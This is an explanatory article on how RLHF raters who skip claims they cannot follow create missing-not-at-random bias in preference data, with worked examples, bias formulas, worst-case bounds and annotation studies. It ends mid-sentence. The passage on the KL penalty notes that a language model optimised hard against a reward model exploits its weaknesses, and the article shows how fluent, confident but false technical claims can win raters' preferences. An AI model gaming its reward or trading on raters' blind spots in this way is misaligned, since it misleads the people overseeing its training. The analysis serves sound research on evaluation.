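# When human raters score only the parts of a response they understand

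## Raters, preference data and missing judgements

Developers train AI chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the developers use many thousands of these choices to adjust the system. The method works only as far as these raters can tell which answer is better, which becomes doubtful when an answer contains material they cannot follow. A judgement that a rater never formed is a missing value, so much of the theory that statisticians have developed since the 1970s for datasets with missing values also applies here. Few studies follow the whole process from what a rater understands to how the trained system behaves, and most of the evidence covers a single step.

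A rater might have to choose between two answers to the medical question of whether someone on blood-pressure tablets may take a common painkiller for a week. Each answer makes ten claims, where a claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. Answer A contains four pieces of practical advice, which the rater follows and finds sound, and six statements about how the body absorbs and clears the two drugs, which the rater cannot follow. Answer B is plainer. The rater can follow eight of its claims and thinks one of them is wrong, but cannot follow the other two. Both answers are polite, and A sounds more confident.

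*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general situation, in which the quality of the answers could in principle be established, but the model knows more about the task than its raters do and is still trained on their preferences. AISI also observes that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It considers it an open question whether such cues work for AI models in expert domains.

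### From a choice to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which records which of two answers a rater chose. They use this data to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

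The link between choices and numbers is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same question. Then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is a logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it to reduce −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

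Adding 5 to every reward leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statisticians' survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward. (A quantity is identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it.) No particular level of reward corresponds to "true". Lambert also notes that the chosen answer in the raw data is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong.

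Optimisation then works on this learned number. Developers look for the version of the language model that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the instruction-trained one, and τ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for what developers want, and a language model pushed hard enough will exploit its weaknesses. Lambert describes a check that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised against one of them. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A check of this kind catches quirks of one reward model. It would not catch a gap common to both halves,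 and if no rater understood the pharmacology, both halves have that gap.

### Truth, comprehension and what gets recorded

For each claim, let T = 1 if the claim is true and T = 0 if it is false. Let R = 1 if the rater understands the claim well enough to judge it, and R = 0 if the claim gets no judgement of its own. Let X be everything the dataset records about the claim and the rater, such as topic, length and the rater's background. An answer's rated-only score is the share of its rated claims that the rater judged true. Answer A scores 4 out of 4 and answer B scores 7 out of 8.

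Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, use the same kind of indicator to study which items to send to a labeller who may decline to answer. They assume that, given the recorded features, whether the labeller answers is independent of the true label, and that every label returned is correct. Their mathematics depends on both assumptions, and the example of the medical rater gives reason to doubt both.

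Rubin introduced terms for the reasons data might be missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online textbook on missing data, illustrates his categories with a weighing scale. Each category has a counterpart in answer rating.

Judgements are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every claim has the same chance of going unrated. This is like losing some weight measurements because the scale's battery ran out. In answer rating, a platform might save money by showing each rater a random half of the claims. The probability that a claim is rated, P(R = 1), is then constant, and the only harm is a smaller sample.

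Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things that were recorded. For example, a weighing scale may fail more often on soft surfaces, but someone has noted the surface each time. Similarly, suppose raters without medical training skip 60% of pharmacology claims and 5% of lifestyle advice, but within each topic they skip true and false claims equally often. In symbols, P(R = 1 | T, X) = P(R = 1 | X). An analyst who knows the topic and the rater's background can then compare claims on the same topic, scored by raters with the same background.

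Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything recorded. This happens, for example, when a scale fails more often under heavy objects. Similarly, a false account of how a drug works may be incoherent, so raters give up on it more often than on a true account of the same length and topic.

The literature defines these categories less consistently than textbooks do. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention MCAR and that his MAR condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually arose. Most later authors want the condition to hold for every pattern that could have arisen, as in the formula above. Seaman and colleagues also warn that writing the condition one unit at a time assumes that the units are independent.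 Claims in an answer are seldom independent, because a rater who stops understanding an explanation at the third step may not understand anything after it.

Analysts using likelihood-based or Bayesian methods can ignore why judgements are missing if MAR and a second condition both hold. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) requires the parameters of the missing-data process to be "distinct" from those of the data, which roughly means that learning how raters skip would tell an analyst nothing about which claims are true. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan look at what happens when this second condition fails. If labellers tend to decline borderline cases, a refusal is evidence that the case is borderline. In their test, which replayed real human abstentions on a set of consumer complaints, a method that used the abstentions as evidence had lower average error at the two largest labelling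 budgets than one that only allowed for the chance of getting no label. At the smallest budget, a simpler method that ignored abstention did better. The gain is modest and depends on somebody having recorded the abstentions.

### Why skipping hard claims is MNAR

Ratings can be missing not at random (MNAR) even though no rater checks whether a claim is true before deciding to skip it. It is enough that raters skip hard claims more often, that hard claims are more often false, and that nobody recorded which claims were hard.

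Imagine 200 pharmacology claims of similar length, all put to raters with the same background, so that X is the same for every one of them. Half are easy and half are hard. Of the easy claims 90 are true and 10 false, and raters understand 90% of them. Of the hard claims 60 are true and 40 false, and raters understand 30%. At either level of difficulty, raters are exactly as likely to understand a false claim as a true one. Now pool the two levels, as an analyst without a record of difficulty must:

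| | Claims | Understood (R = 1) | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (T = 1) | 150 | 81 + 18 = 99 | 66% |
| False (T = 0) | 50 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 42% |

So P(R = 1 | T, X) depends on T, and the judgements are MNAR. False claims are overrepresented among the unrated claims, so the rated-only score is too high. The bias could run the other way in a field where the correct account is intricate and the popular error is easy to read. Raters would then skip true claims more often than false ones, and the score would be too low.

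If someone had tagged each claim as easy or hard, the same judgements would be missing at random (MAR). The label therefore depends on both the raters' behaviour and what the dataset records, and collecting better covariates can change it. It is hard to know how much better they need to be. *Ignorable or nonignorable?*, from the same textbook as the weighing-scale example, recounts that Collins, Schafer and Kam called it a "safe bet" in 2001 that some unrecorded variable will be correlated with both the value and its absence. In their simulations of linear regression, leaving out such a variable did negligible damage when no more than a quarter of the data was missing and the variable's correlation with the outcome was 0.4. With half the data missing or a correlation of 0.9, the result depended on the exact form of the missingness. A layperson reading answer A misses six claims in ten, a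 higher proportion than in either of these cases.

The data also cannot show which case applies. Schaefer, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Values in Empirical Research*, a review for medical readers, explain that nobody can verify MNAR from the dataset alone, and that MAR also needs support from background knowledge. In the example, the analyst has 120 judgements and 80 blanks. The blanks look the same whether 14 of the unrated claims are false, as the rated claims would suggest, or 29, which is the true number.

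### Dropped, neutral or filled in

A rater choosing between responses A and B may handle the claims they did not understand in one of three ways, knowingly or not. They may ignore those claims and compare only the rest. They may count each one as neutral, for example as half a true claim. Or they may judge them by their impression of the rest of the answer, concluding that the pharmacology is probably right because the advice was good and the tone assured. Psychologists call this a halo effect when an impression of one part of an answer determines the judgement of another, and experiments on raters give some evidence of how common it is.

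Suppose the rater prefers whichever answer seems to have the larger share of true claims. The verdicts on the understood claims stay fixed, and only the treatment of the others varies:

| Treatment of unrated claims | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4/4 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 | A |
| Neutral, one half each | 7/10 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 | B |
| Filled in as true | 10/10 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 | A |
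| Filled in as false | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 | B |

The dataset records only a letter for the rater's choice. A rater who chose "A" may have set the pharmacology aside or taken it on trust, and these two kinds of rater would respond very differently to an answer with fluent but false pharmacology.

Schaefer and colleagues show what each of these ways of handling missing values does to a simulated dataset of 500 people's heights and weights, which have a correlation of 0.52. In their example, 153 of the heights are missing completely at random (MCAR). Dropping the incomplete cases gives 0.52 again, with a wider margin of error. Filling every gap with the average height, much like scoring a claim as neutral, lowers the correlation to 0.43. Predicting each missing height from the person's weight raises it to 0.69. A rater who infers the quality of an answer's pharmacology from the quality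 of its advice does something similar, which makes the parts of the answer seem to agree with each other more than they do. Because the gaps were random, both distortions came from the filling alone. Dropping the incomplete cases preserved the correlation for the same reason, and Schaefer and colleagues warn that this method gives unbiased estimates only under MCAR.

Common methods of collecting preferences give raters no way to report that they couldn't judge part of a response. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons, with three to five annotators on each. The annotators chose one of six strengths of preference or "neither response is valid" and justified their choice in one or two sentences, but they had no option for "I could not judge this". The project reduced the problem by recruiting people with relevant degrees for science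 questions and encouraging annotators to check facts with web searches. But its clean-up kept only the three annotations that agreed best for each comparison. If only one annotator in five understood a claim well enough to see that it was false, that person's rating could be discarded as an outlier.

Other projects force raters to choose between answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets rarely let raters express indifference between two answers, because a tie seems to carry no useful information.

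*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had annotators choose between two long research reports, with no ties permitted, and relied on a majority vote of at least three people to settle doubtful cases. Its guidelines warn against the common mistake of deciding after skimming the first few paragraphs, and require a fixed reading order to prevent it. This order ensures that annotators read everything, but not that they understand it.

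Some interfaces record R, but for units much larger than a claim. Raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) could skip a whole task if it fell outside their practice area. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), annotators sorted short texts into categories and entered 0 when unsure. Neither design would help with answer A, where the rater is confident about four claims but doesn't understand six.

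Giving raters an explicit option not to judge matters because people tend to answer whatever they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey research in which respondents without an opinion gave one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and in which adding a "don't know" option changed the results dramatically. The paper focuses on contested questions of value and accepts that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences. Extending the survey findings from people who lack an opinion to raters who don't understand a response is an inference, though a fairly small one.

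### Not understanding and judging wrongly

A rater can also understand a claim and still judge it wrongly. Someone who reads "take the tablet with food" and mistakenly thinks this is bad advice has R = 1 and a false verdict. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan separate this problem from missing judgements by assuming that it doesn't occur.

Researchers can measure wrong verdicts by giving raters claims whose truth is known and counting the mistakes. If different raters make different mistakes, a majority vote will remove many of them. Neither method helps much with a claim that no rater understood. Five raters who don't know pharmacology will either leave a claim about a drug unjudged or guess based on the response's confident tone, which is the same for all of them.

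Such guesses are hard to handle because they are indistinguishable from considered judgements in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues propose finding empty responses by asking the same question twice and seeing whether the answer changes. This should expose a rater who picks at random, but not one who always trusts a confident tone, since the tone is the same the second time. Asking raters whether they followed each claim before asking whether it is true would separate guesses from considered judgements more directly, if people can tell when they have not understood something.

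## How much skipped claims distort a score

A rated-only score can be wrong even when the rater makes no mistakes. To see the effect of skipping by itself, assume for now that raters correctly judge every claim they understand. Three new answers to a single question, each making 100 claims, will serve as the example:

| Answer | Claims understood | True among these | True among the unrated | True share overall |
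|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 (96%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0.78 |
| B | 90 | 81 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0.90 |
| C | 40 | 40 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 1.00 |

A and C are technical, and B is plain. C is the most accurate and A the least. Nearly all of A's false claims are in passages the rater can't follow. Someone who sees just the rater's verdicts knows only the first two columns of figures.

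### The covariance formula

Pick one claim at random from an answer. The probability that it is true, E[T], is the answer's true share. The rated-only score is E[T | R = 1], the same probability among understood claims. Because T and R are always 0 or 1, their product RT is 1 only for claims that are both understood and true, so

E[T | R = 1] = E[RT] / P(R = 1)

The covariance of R and T is E[RT] − P(R = 1) × E[T]. Dividing it by P(R = 1) gives the bias of the rated-only score:

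E[T | R = 1] − E[T] = Cov(R, T) / P(R = 1)

The covariance is positive if understood claims are true more often than unrated ones, negative if they are true less often, and zero if both are true equally often. The denominator is the share of claims the rater understands, which is 0.50 for answer A. Of that answer's 100 claims, 48 are both understood and true, so the covariance is 0.48 − 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.09. Dividing by 0.50 gives a bias of 0.18, the difference between the rated-only score of 0.96 and the true share of 0.78.

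An equivalent form is easier to use by hand:

bias = share unrated × (true share among understood claims − true share among unrated claims)

For A this is 0.50 × (0.96 − 0.60) = 0.18 again. For B and C the difference in brackets is zero, so their scores are exact. A high skip rate distorts a score only when the rated and skipped claims differ in how often they are true. C's rater skips 60 of 100 claims, but this doesn't affect the score because all of C's claims are true.

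Survey statisticians use nearly the same formula for people who don't answer questionnaires. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to Bethlehem, whose version replaces R with each person's probability of responding. For a pool of raters, the counterpart would be the share of raters who understand a given claim. Flygare and Hedlin add that the nonresponse itself makes the covariance hard to estimate. The same difficulty arises with A, because the calculation needs the 60% figure, which describes claims nobody judged.

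The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the error in 2018 as a product of three terms, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out as

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of claims, n the number rated, ρ the correlation between being rated and being true, and σ the standard deviation of T. For A, ρ is about 0.43, the square root is 1 and σ is about 0.41, so the error is again 0.18. The middle term depends only on the ratio of unrated to rated claims, so the error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If a developer collected 10,000 claims like A's and raters understood 5,000 of them, the score would still be off by 0.18. Checking five claims picked at random from the 10,000 would typically give an error of about the same size.

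Judgements can be missing at random (MAR) and still give a biased rated-only score. In the earlier example of 200 pharmacology claims, the rated-only score is 99/120 = 0.825, but the true share is 0.75. Tagging each claim as easy or hard makes the judgements MAR but doesn't change the rated-only score. To correct the bias, the analyst has to score the easy claims (0.90) and hard claims (0.60) separately, then average the two scores, weighted by how many of the 200 claims are of each kind. Half are easy and half are hard, so the average is 0.75, the true share.

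### Giving unrated claims a fixed credit

Ranked by rated-only score, the example comes out as C, A, B, and A wrongly beats B. The neutral treatment, which counts each unrated claim as half true, gives a different order:

| Answer | True share | Rated-only score | Unrated claims count one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Now B correctly beats A, but C, which contains no errors, comes last. With a credit of c for each unrated claim, the error is the share unrated × (c − true share among unrated claims). Here c is 0.50, so C loses 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 because all its unrated claims are true, while A loses only 0.05. Exact scores would require a c of 0.60 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. A single c puts all three in the right order only if it is between 0.82 and 0.825, and nobody could pick that range without already knowing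 which claims are true.

Evaluators use both kinds of rule, mostly with automatic judges. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) excludes abstentions when comparing judges' scores. *SSA-COMET* (2025), a study of machine translation for African languages, gives 0.5 to translations for which a language model returned no usable score, and warns that discarding them could introduce selection bias. *Nomad* (2026) gives 0.25 to claims whose cited sources it cannot retrieve. In the example, a credit of 0.25 produces the same order as 0.5, with C last.

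Whether missing judgements are counted as zero or left out can affect a score more than the method being tested. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one language model with five methods meant to make its answers more accurate. One method shortened answers so much that most contained no checkable claim. On one set of prompts, its average score was 0.101 if those answers counted as zero and 0.781 if they were left out. Another method raised the model's accuracy on the factual questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model also declined more questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. In both cases, judgements were missing because the model said less, rather than because a rater didn't understand the response, but leaving them out affects the calculation in the same way.

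*FactBench* (2024) provides some direct evidence on whether half credit is sensible. Its automatic fact-checker labels claims as supported, unsupported or undecidable, and its hallucination score gives an undecidable claim half the penalty of an unsupported one. To choose that weight, two annotators investigated 570 undecidable claims and found 57% of them true, which makes one half close to right on average. But the figure was 68% for GPT-4o's claims and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B's, so the rule is too harsh on GPT-4o and about right for Llama.

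### When biases cancel

Preference data only records which answer a rater preferred, so what matters is the error in the difference between two scores:

measured difference − true difference = bias of A − bias of B

A's rated-only score is 0.06 higher than B's, but its true share is 0.12 lower. The 0.18 discrepancy is A's bias minus B's, and B's bias is zero. A bias that both answers share cancels out when their scores are compared, just as a constant added to every reward cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. A scores higher than B only if its bias exceeds B's by more than the true gap of 0.12.

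The bias cancels out when we instead compare A with another technical answer, D. The rater understands 50 of D's 100 claims. Of those, 88% are true, as are 52% of the rest. D's true share is 0.70 and its rated-only score is 0.88, so its bias is 0.18, the same as A's. A therefore beats D by 0.08 on either measure, even though the rater ignores half of each answer.

Exactly equal biases are rare, partly because a score can't go above 1. An answer with a true share of 0.90 can't have a bias of 0.18. A more natural assumption is that raters understand true claims at one rate and false claims at another, and that the same two rates apply to both answers. Bayes' rule then gives

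odds of truth among understood claims = odds of truth overall × P(R = 1 | T = 1) / P(R = 1 | T = 0)

In answer A, raters understand 48 of the 78 true claims (62%) and 2 of the 22 false ones (9%), so the multiplier is about 6.8. If B's style hid errors equally well, its true odds of 9 to 1 would become about 61 to 1, for a rated-only score of 0.98. The bias would be 0.18 for A and 0.08 for B, but B would still rightly score higher than A, which gets 0.96. A multiplier of any size preserves the order of the answers if it is the same for all of them.

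This is plausible when a rater compares two drafts from the same model, on the same topic and at the same level of difficulty. A pairwise comparison also removes differences between raters, because one person reads both drafts. It is much less plausible when one answer is plain and the other technical, as with B and A. The rater sees most of the plain answer's false claims but few of the technical answer's, so the multiplier is near 1 for the plain answer and well above 1 for the technical one.

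Skipped claims can bias two models' scores differently even when both models answer the same questions. In *FactBench*, Llama 3.1 405B had the smallest proportion of unsupported claims among the models tested, but the largest proportion of undecidable ones. This was mainly because it often used subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known", which the fact-checker tended to label undecidable. Since the main score counted undecidable claims as unsupported, the model did no better than Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model from the same family. Dropping undecidable claims would have improved its score. The fact-checker was an automated system that searched the web, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

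### When raters also misjudge what they understand

Now drop the assumption that raters judge understood claims correctly. Let J be the rater's verdict, with J = 1 for "true". The error of the recorded score has two parts:

E[J | R = 1] − E[T] = Cov(R, T) / P(R = 1) + E[J − T | R = 1]

The second part is the share of understood claims that the rater wrongly accepts, minus the share that the rater wrongly rejects. Suppose that in every answer, the rater accepts 95% of the true claims they understand and 30% of the false ones. The scores for A, B and C become about 0.92, 0.89 and 0.95. Differences between answers shrink to 65% of what they were (0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65), but the order stays the same, with A still wrongly ahead of B. Error rates that are the same for every answer make comparisons noisier without reversing them. But if an assured tone makes the rater more lenient towards one answer,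 the second part can change the order by itself.

The two parts can also offset each other. If a rater correctly rejects both of the false claims they understand in A but wrongly rejects 9 of the 48 true ones, the score is 39 out of 50, or 0.78, which is exactly the true share. An audit that compared only the final score with an expert's would not detect a problem.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) deals with the same mix of errors in surveys. It calculates Meng's ρ from a survey's total error against a known benchmark, which includes effects such as question wording as well as selection. This makes ρ a general index of data quality rather than just the correlation between whether people answer and what they answer. Separating the two sources of error in ratings would require both a benchmark and a record of which claims the rater understood.

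Wrong verdicts can distort a score as much as skipped claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged. On the claims where the two agreed, about 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If those rates held for an answer in which the checker accepted half the claims, the true share would be about 0.97 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.66, so the score of 0.50 would be 0.16 too low. That error is nearly as large as A's skipping bias, but in the opposite direction. One cause is that the checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one when it finds no evidence for it.

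### The worst case

Returning to correct verdicts, one can ask what the ratings establish with no assumption at all about the unrated claims. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general answer. At one extreme all the unrated claims are false, and at the other all of them are true, so

P(R = 1) × E[T | R = 1] ≤ E[T] ≤ P(R = 1) × E[T | R = 1] + P(R = 0)

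For the three answers this gives:

| Answer | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Each interval is as wide as the share of claims that went unrated. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive the same bounds for customer ratings. On a scale from 1 to M, the width is M − 1 times the share missing, so if half the ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the interval for the average is two points wide. They also explain that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is guaranteed to contain the true average without further information or assumptions.

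All three intervals overlap, so every order of A, B and C is compatible with the ratings. B's score minus A's could be anything from 0.81 − 0.98 = −0.17 to 0.91 − 0.48 = 0.43. Collecting more verdicts from the same kind of rater would not narrow the intervals, because they already assume that the analyst has perfect knowledge of the claims these raters understand.

The bounds also provide the best argument for counting each unrated claim as one half. This puts the score at the midpoint of its interval, so the error is at most half the unrated share, while any other fixed credit allows a larger error. C's error reaches this maximum. The ratings alone establish a ranking only if two midpoints differ by more than half the combined width of their intervals. The midpoints for A and B differ by 0.13, and ranking them would require a difference of more than 0.30.

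*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of automatic judges for a dental-hygiene coach, found that the judge with the most gaps was missing 0.6% of its scores. The gaps were not random, but they changed no judge's average on any criterion by more than 0.015. When so few scores are missing, how one treats the gaps hardly matters. It could matter more when a layperson rates a technical answer, because they may skip a much larger share of the claims.

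Two answers are also easier to compare when they share some claims. Suppose the 10 claims that the rater couldn't follow in B are also among the 50 they couldn't follow in A. These 10 add the same amount to both scores whether they are true or false, so they don't affect the difference. Only the 40 claims that A makes alone are still in doubt, and B's possible advantage over A runs from −0.07 to 0.33, which is a third narrower than the original range.

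Assumptions can narrow the intervals further, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. One seemingly mild assumption is that unrated claims are true no more often than understood ones. It lowers the top of A's interval to 0.96 and of B's to 0.90, but the intervals still overlap. To be certain that B wins, an analyst would have to be confident that fewer than 66% of A's unrated claims are true. If more than 86% are true, A is certain to win. Between those figures, the result also depends on B's unrated claims. An expert might be able to defend a figure for a particular topic. Chen and colleagues narrow such intervals with predictions from a language model, which requires a different kind of assumption.

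### Why ratings cannot reveal which case applies

The most common assumption is MAR. With no other information recorded about the claims, it implies that A's unrated claims are true as often as its understood ones, and that A's true share is 0.96. An analyst might hope to test this against the ratings. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is impossible in general. Whatever missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model someone fits to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. Answer A is a small case of it:

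| Model of answer A | True share | Chance of understanding a true claim | Chance of understanding a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAR, errors hidden | 0.78 | 62% | 9% |
| MAR | 0.96 | 50% | 50% |
| MNAR, truths hidden | 0.98 | 49% | 100% |

All three rows predict the same record of 48 claims judged true, 2 judged false and 50 unrated. The first row is correct, but all three would fit that record perfectly in a statistical test.

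The proof splits a model of incomplete data into two factors. The first describes the observed values and which values are missing, and the second describes the missing values given the observed ones. The data can test only the first factor. Molenberghs and colleagues keep it and replace the second with the model's distribution for the missing values given the observed ones, ignoring which values are missing. The probabilities of the possible missing values add up to 1 both before and after the change, so the fit stays the same.

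*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) refines this result. The replacement always preserves the fit, but it produces a MAR model only under a further condition, which A's ratings do not satisfy. The first model in the table gives any claim a 78% chance of being true, so the replacement counts 39 of the 50 unrated claims as true. The overall share becomes 0.87, while understood claims are still true 96% of the time, so the new model is MNAR too. Repeating the step brings the overall share closer to 0.96, where understood and unrated claims are equally likely to be true. For values with finitely many possibilities, such as true and false, Morikawa and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Robins and Gill that some MAR model matches any set of observed data. The practical conclusion therefore still holds for ratings of claims.

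Several standard corrections can also agree and still be wrong. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, note that when every case has some chance of being fully observed, at most one MAR distribution can match the observed data. Any method that assumes only MAR will approach that distribution as data accumulates, whether or not the assumption is true. For A, all such methods would converge to 0.96. Mathur and colleagues also show that adding the wrong variable to the analysis can break MAR where it previously held, so using more recorded information is not always safer.

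However, MNAR judgements do not always bias the score. Morikawa and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to ratings. Raters read a three-step explanation. A third of them judge all three steps, a third stop after two and a third stop after one. The third step is true half the time overall, but it is true in three cases out of four where raters stopped after two steps, and in one case out of four where they stopped after one. These differences cancel, so the third step's rated-only score is correct, and the records look the same as if raters had stopped at random. But anyone who filled in the missing verdicts of those who stopped after two steps would wrongly give the third step an even chance of being true.

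The theorem still allows specific models to be tested. Two claims that may each be true, false or unrated give nine possible records, so eight proportions can vary freely. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) considers models with enough independence assumptions to have only seven parameters, and data can contradict these models. A contradiction would rule out only the model tested, not other MNAR or MAR models. Assuming a particular mathematical form for the data can also separate MAR from MNAR. But the data then cannot show whether the assumed form is right, as *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) observes in discussing the 2008 theorem. All these results assume a verdict on each understood claim, whereas preference data usually contains only a choice between whole answers.

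Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey whose true answer later became known. A month before Slovenia voted on independence in December 1990, pollsters asked people whether they would attend the vote and whether they favoured independence, and many replied "don't know". The aim was to estimate the proportion who would attend and vote yes. Using only people who had answered every question gave 0.928. An analysis that assumed answers were missing at random (MAR) gave 0.892, a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model gave 0.782, and the worst-case bounds were 0.694 and 0.904. The estimate from complete answers falls outside the bounds because it leaves out 86 people who said "no" to one question and "don't know" to the other, and so could not be counted as attending and voting yes. Several MNAR models fit the survey data perfectly but gave widely different estimates.

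The actual result was 0.885, very close to the MAR estimate. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis, and for this survey it is. But the vote was needed to tell the estimates apart, because several of them fitted the survey data equally well. MAR is also less likely to hold for raters. Slovenians who didn't know how to answer may have been much like other voters, but the claims a rater can't follow are probably the hard ones, which may be false more often.

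## What annotation records show about skipped material

The argument that ratings will be biased depends on two assumptions: raters skip hard material, and hard material is more often false. Researchers can test the first with any dataset that records which items each rater declined to judge. To test the second, they need another way to check whether the skipped items are true, which few datasets provide.

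### Ten workers and 2,999 complaints

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* presents a public dataset that records every time a worker declined to label an item. The researchers hired freelancers online and gave each one 3,000 consumer complaints about financial products to sort into six categories, such as mortgages and student loans. Workers earned $120 for the full set and nothing if they stopped early. The instructions estimated 20 to 25 hours for the job, or 24 to 30 seconds per complaint. Abstaining was as valid as naming a category, so workers could save some thought without losing pay.

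Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan reanalysed the work of the ten people who did this, using 2,999 complaints because one had no text. The worker who skipped least categorised about 97% of them, and the one who skipped most about 75%. To see whether difficulty mattered, they used a statistical classifier that predicts a complaint's category and measured how unsure it was. Their measure is entropy,

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

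where each p is the probability that the classifier gives to one category. With two categories, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.20. On the tenth of complaints with the lowest entropy, workers gave a category 97.2% of the time. On the tenth with the highest, they did so 82.7% of the time. The skip rate therefore rose from 2.8% to 17.3%, about sixfold.

So people do skip what is hard, at least in this task. But entropy measures what is hard for a classifier, which may differ from what is hard for a person. A complaint about a debt collector pursuing a car loan is ambiguous to both, but software might easily classify a paragraph of pharmacology that a lay reader can't understand.

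It is harder to say whether people skip wrong material more often than correct material, partly because a complaint has a category and can't be true or false. The closest counterpart would be skipping, say, vehicle-loan complaints more often than equally hard mortgage complaints. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume in their model that this doesn't happen. The dataset would allow at least a rough check because it includes a reference category even for skipped complaints, but they don't test the assumption.

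The reanalysis also can't show whether workers would have chosen the wrong category if they had been made to answer, because it replaced every answer they did give with the reference category to keep labelling mistakes out of the results. Some cases in the original annotations suggest they might have. In one complaint, a borrower describes repeated calls to their workplace about a car loan. Three workers chose "vehicle loan", which is the reference category, three chose "debt collection", one chose "student loan" and three abstained, so four of the seven who answered were wrong. A systematic test would check how often the other workers were wrong about each complaint that a worker skipped, but neither paper makes that comparison.

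The same project collected labels for news stories and film plots from other groups of workers, and the averages for the three tasks give a reason for caution:

| Task | Average accuracy | Average share skipped | Items that every worker got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 78.6% | 7.9% | 36 |
| News stories | 74.1% | 3.4% | 89 |
| Film plots | 56.5% | 3.0% | 16 |

Workers skipped least on the task where they made the most mistakes. This suggests that people skip when they feel unsure, and that they can be wrong without feeling unsure. But with only three tasks and different people on each, the pattern could be a coincidence, and a film's genre is partly a matter of taste. None of the ten workers skipped a news item reporting that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. Nine filed it under business and one under sports, but the reference category was world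 news.

The complaints also suggest how large the bias might be. If raters skipped 7.9% of claims, and the skipped claims were true 30 percentage points less often than the others, the rated-only score would be too high by only 0.079 × 0.30 = 0.024. At the 17.3% skip rate of the hardest complaints, it would be too high by 0.05. The bias could be much larger for a rater who skips half of a technical answer, but no one has shown that the pattern in the complaints continues that far.

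### What an abstention reveals

Since a refusal can be evidence that a case is borderline, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also calculate how much it is worth. Let r be the probability that the worker responds to a complaint with a given text. The information that a classifier gains from asking is

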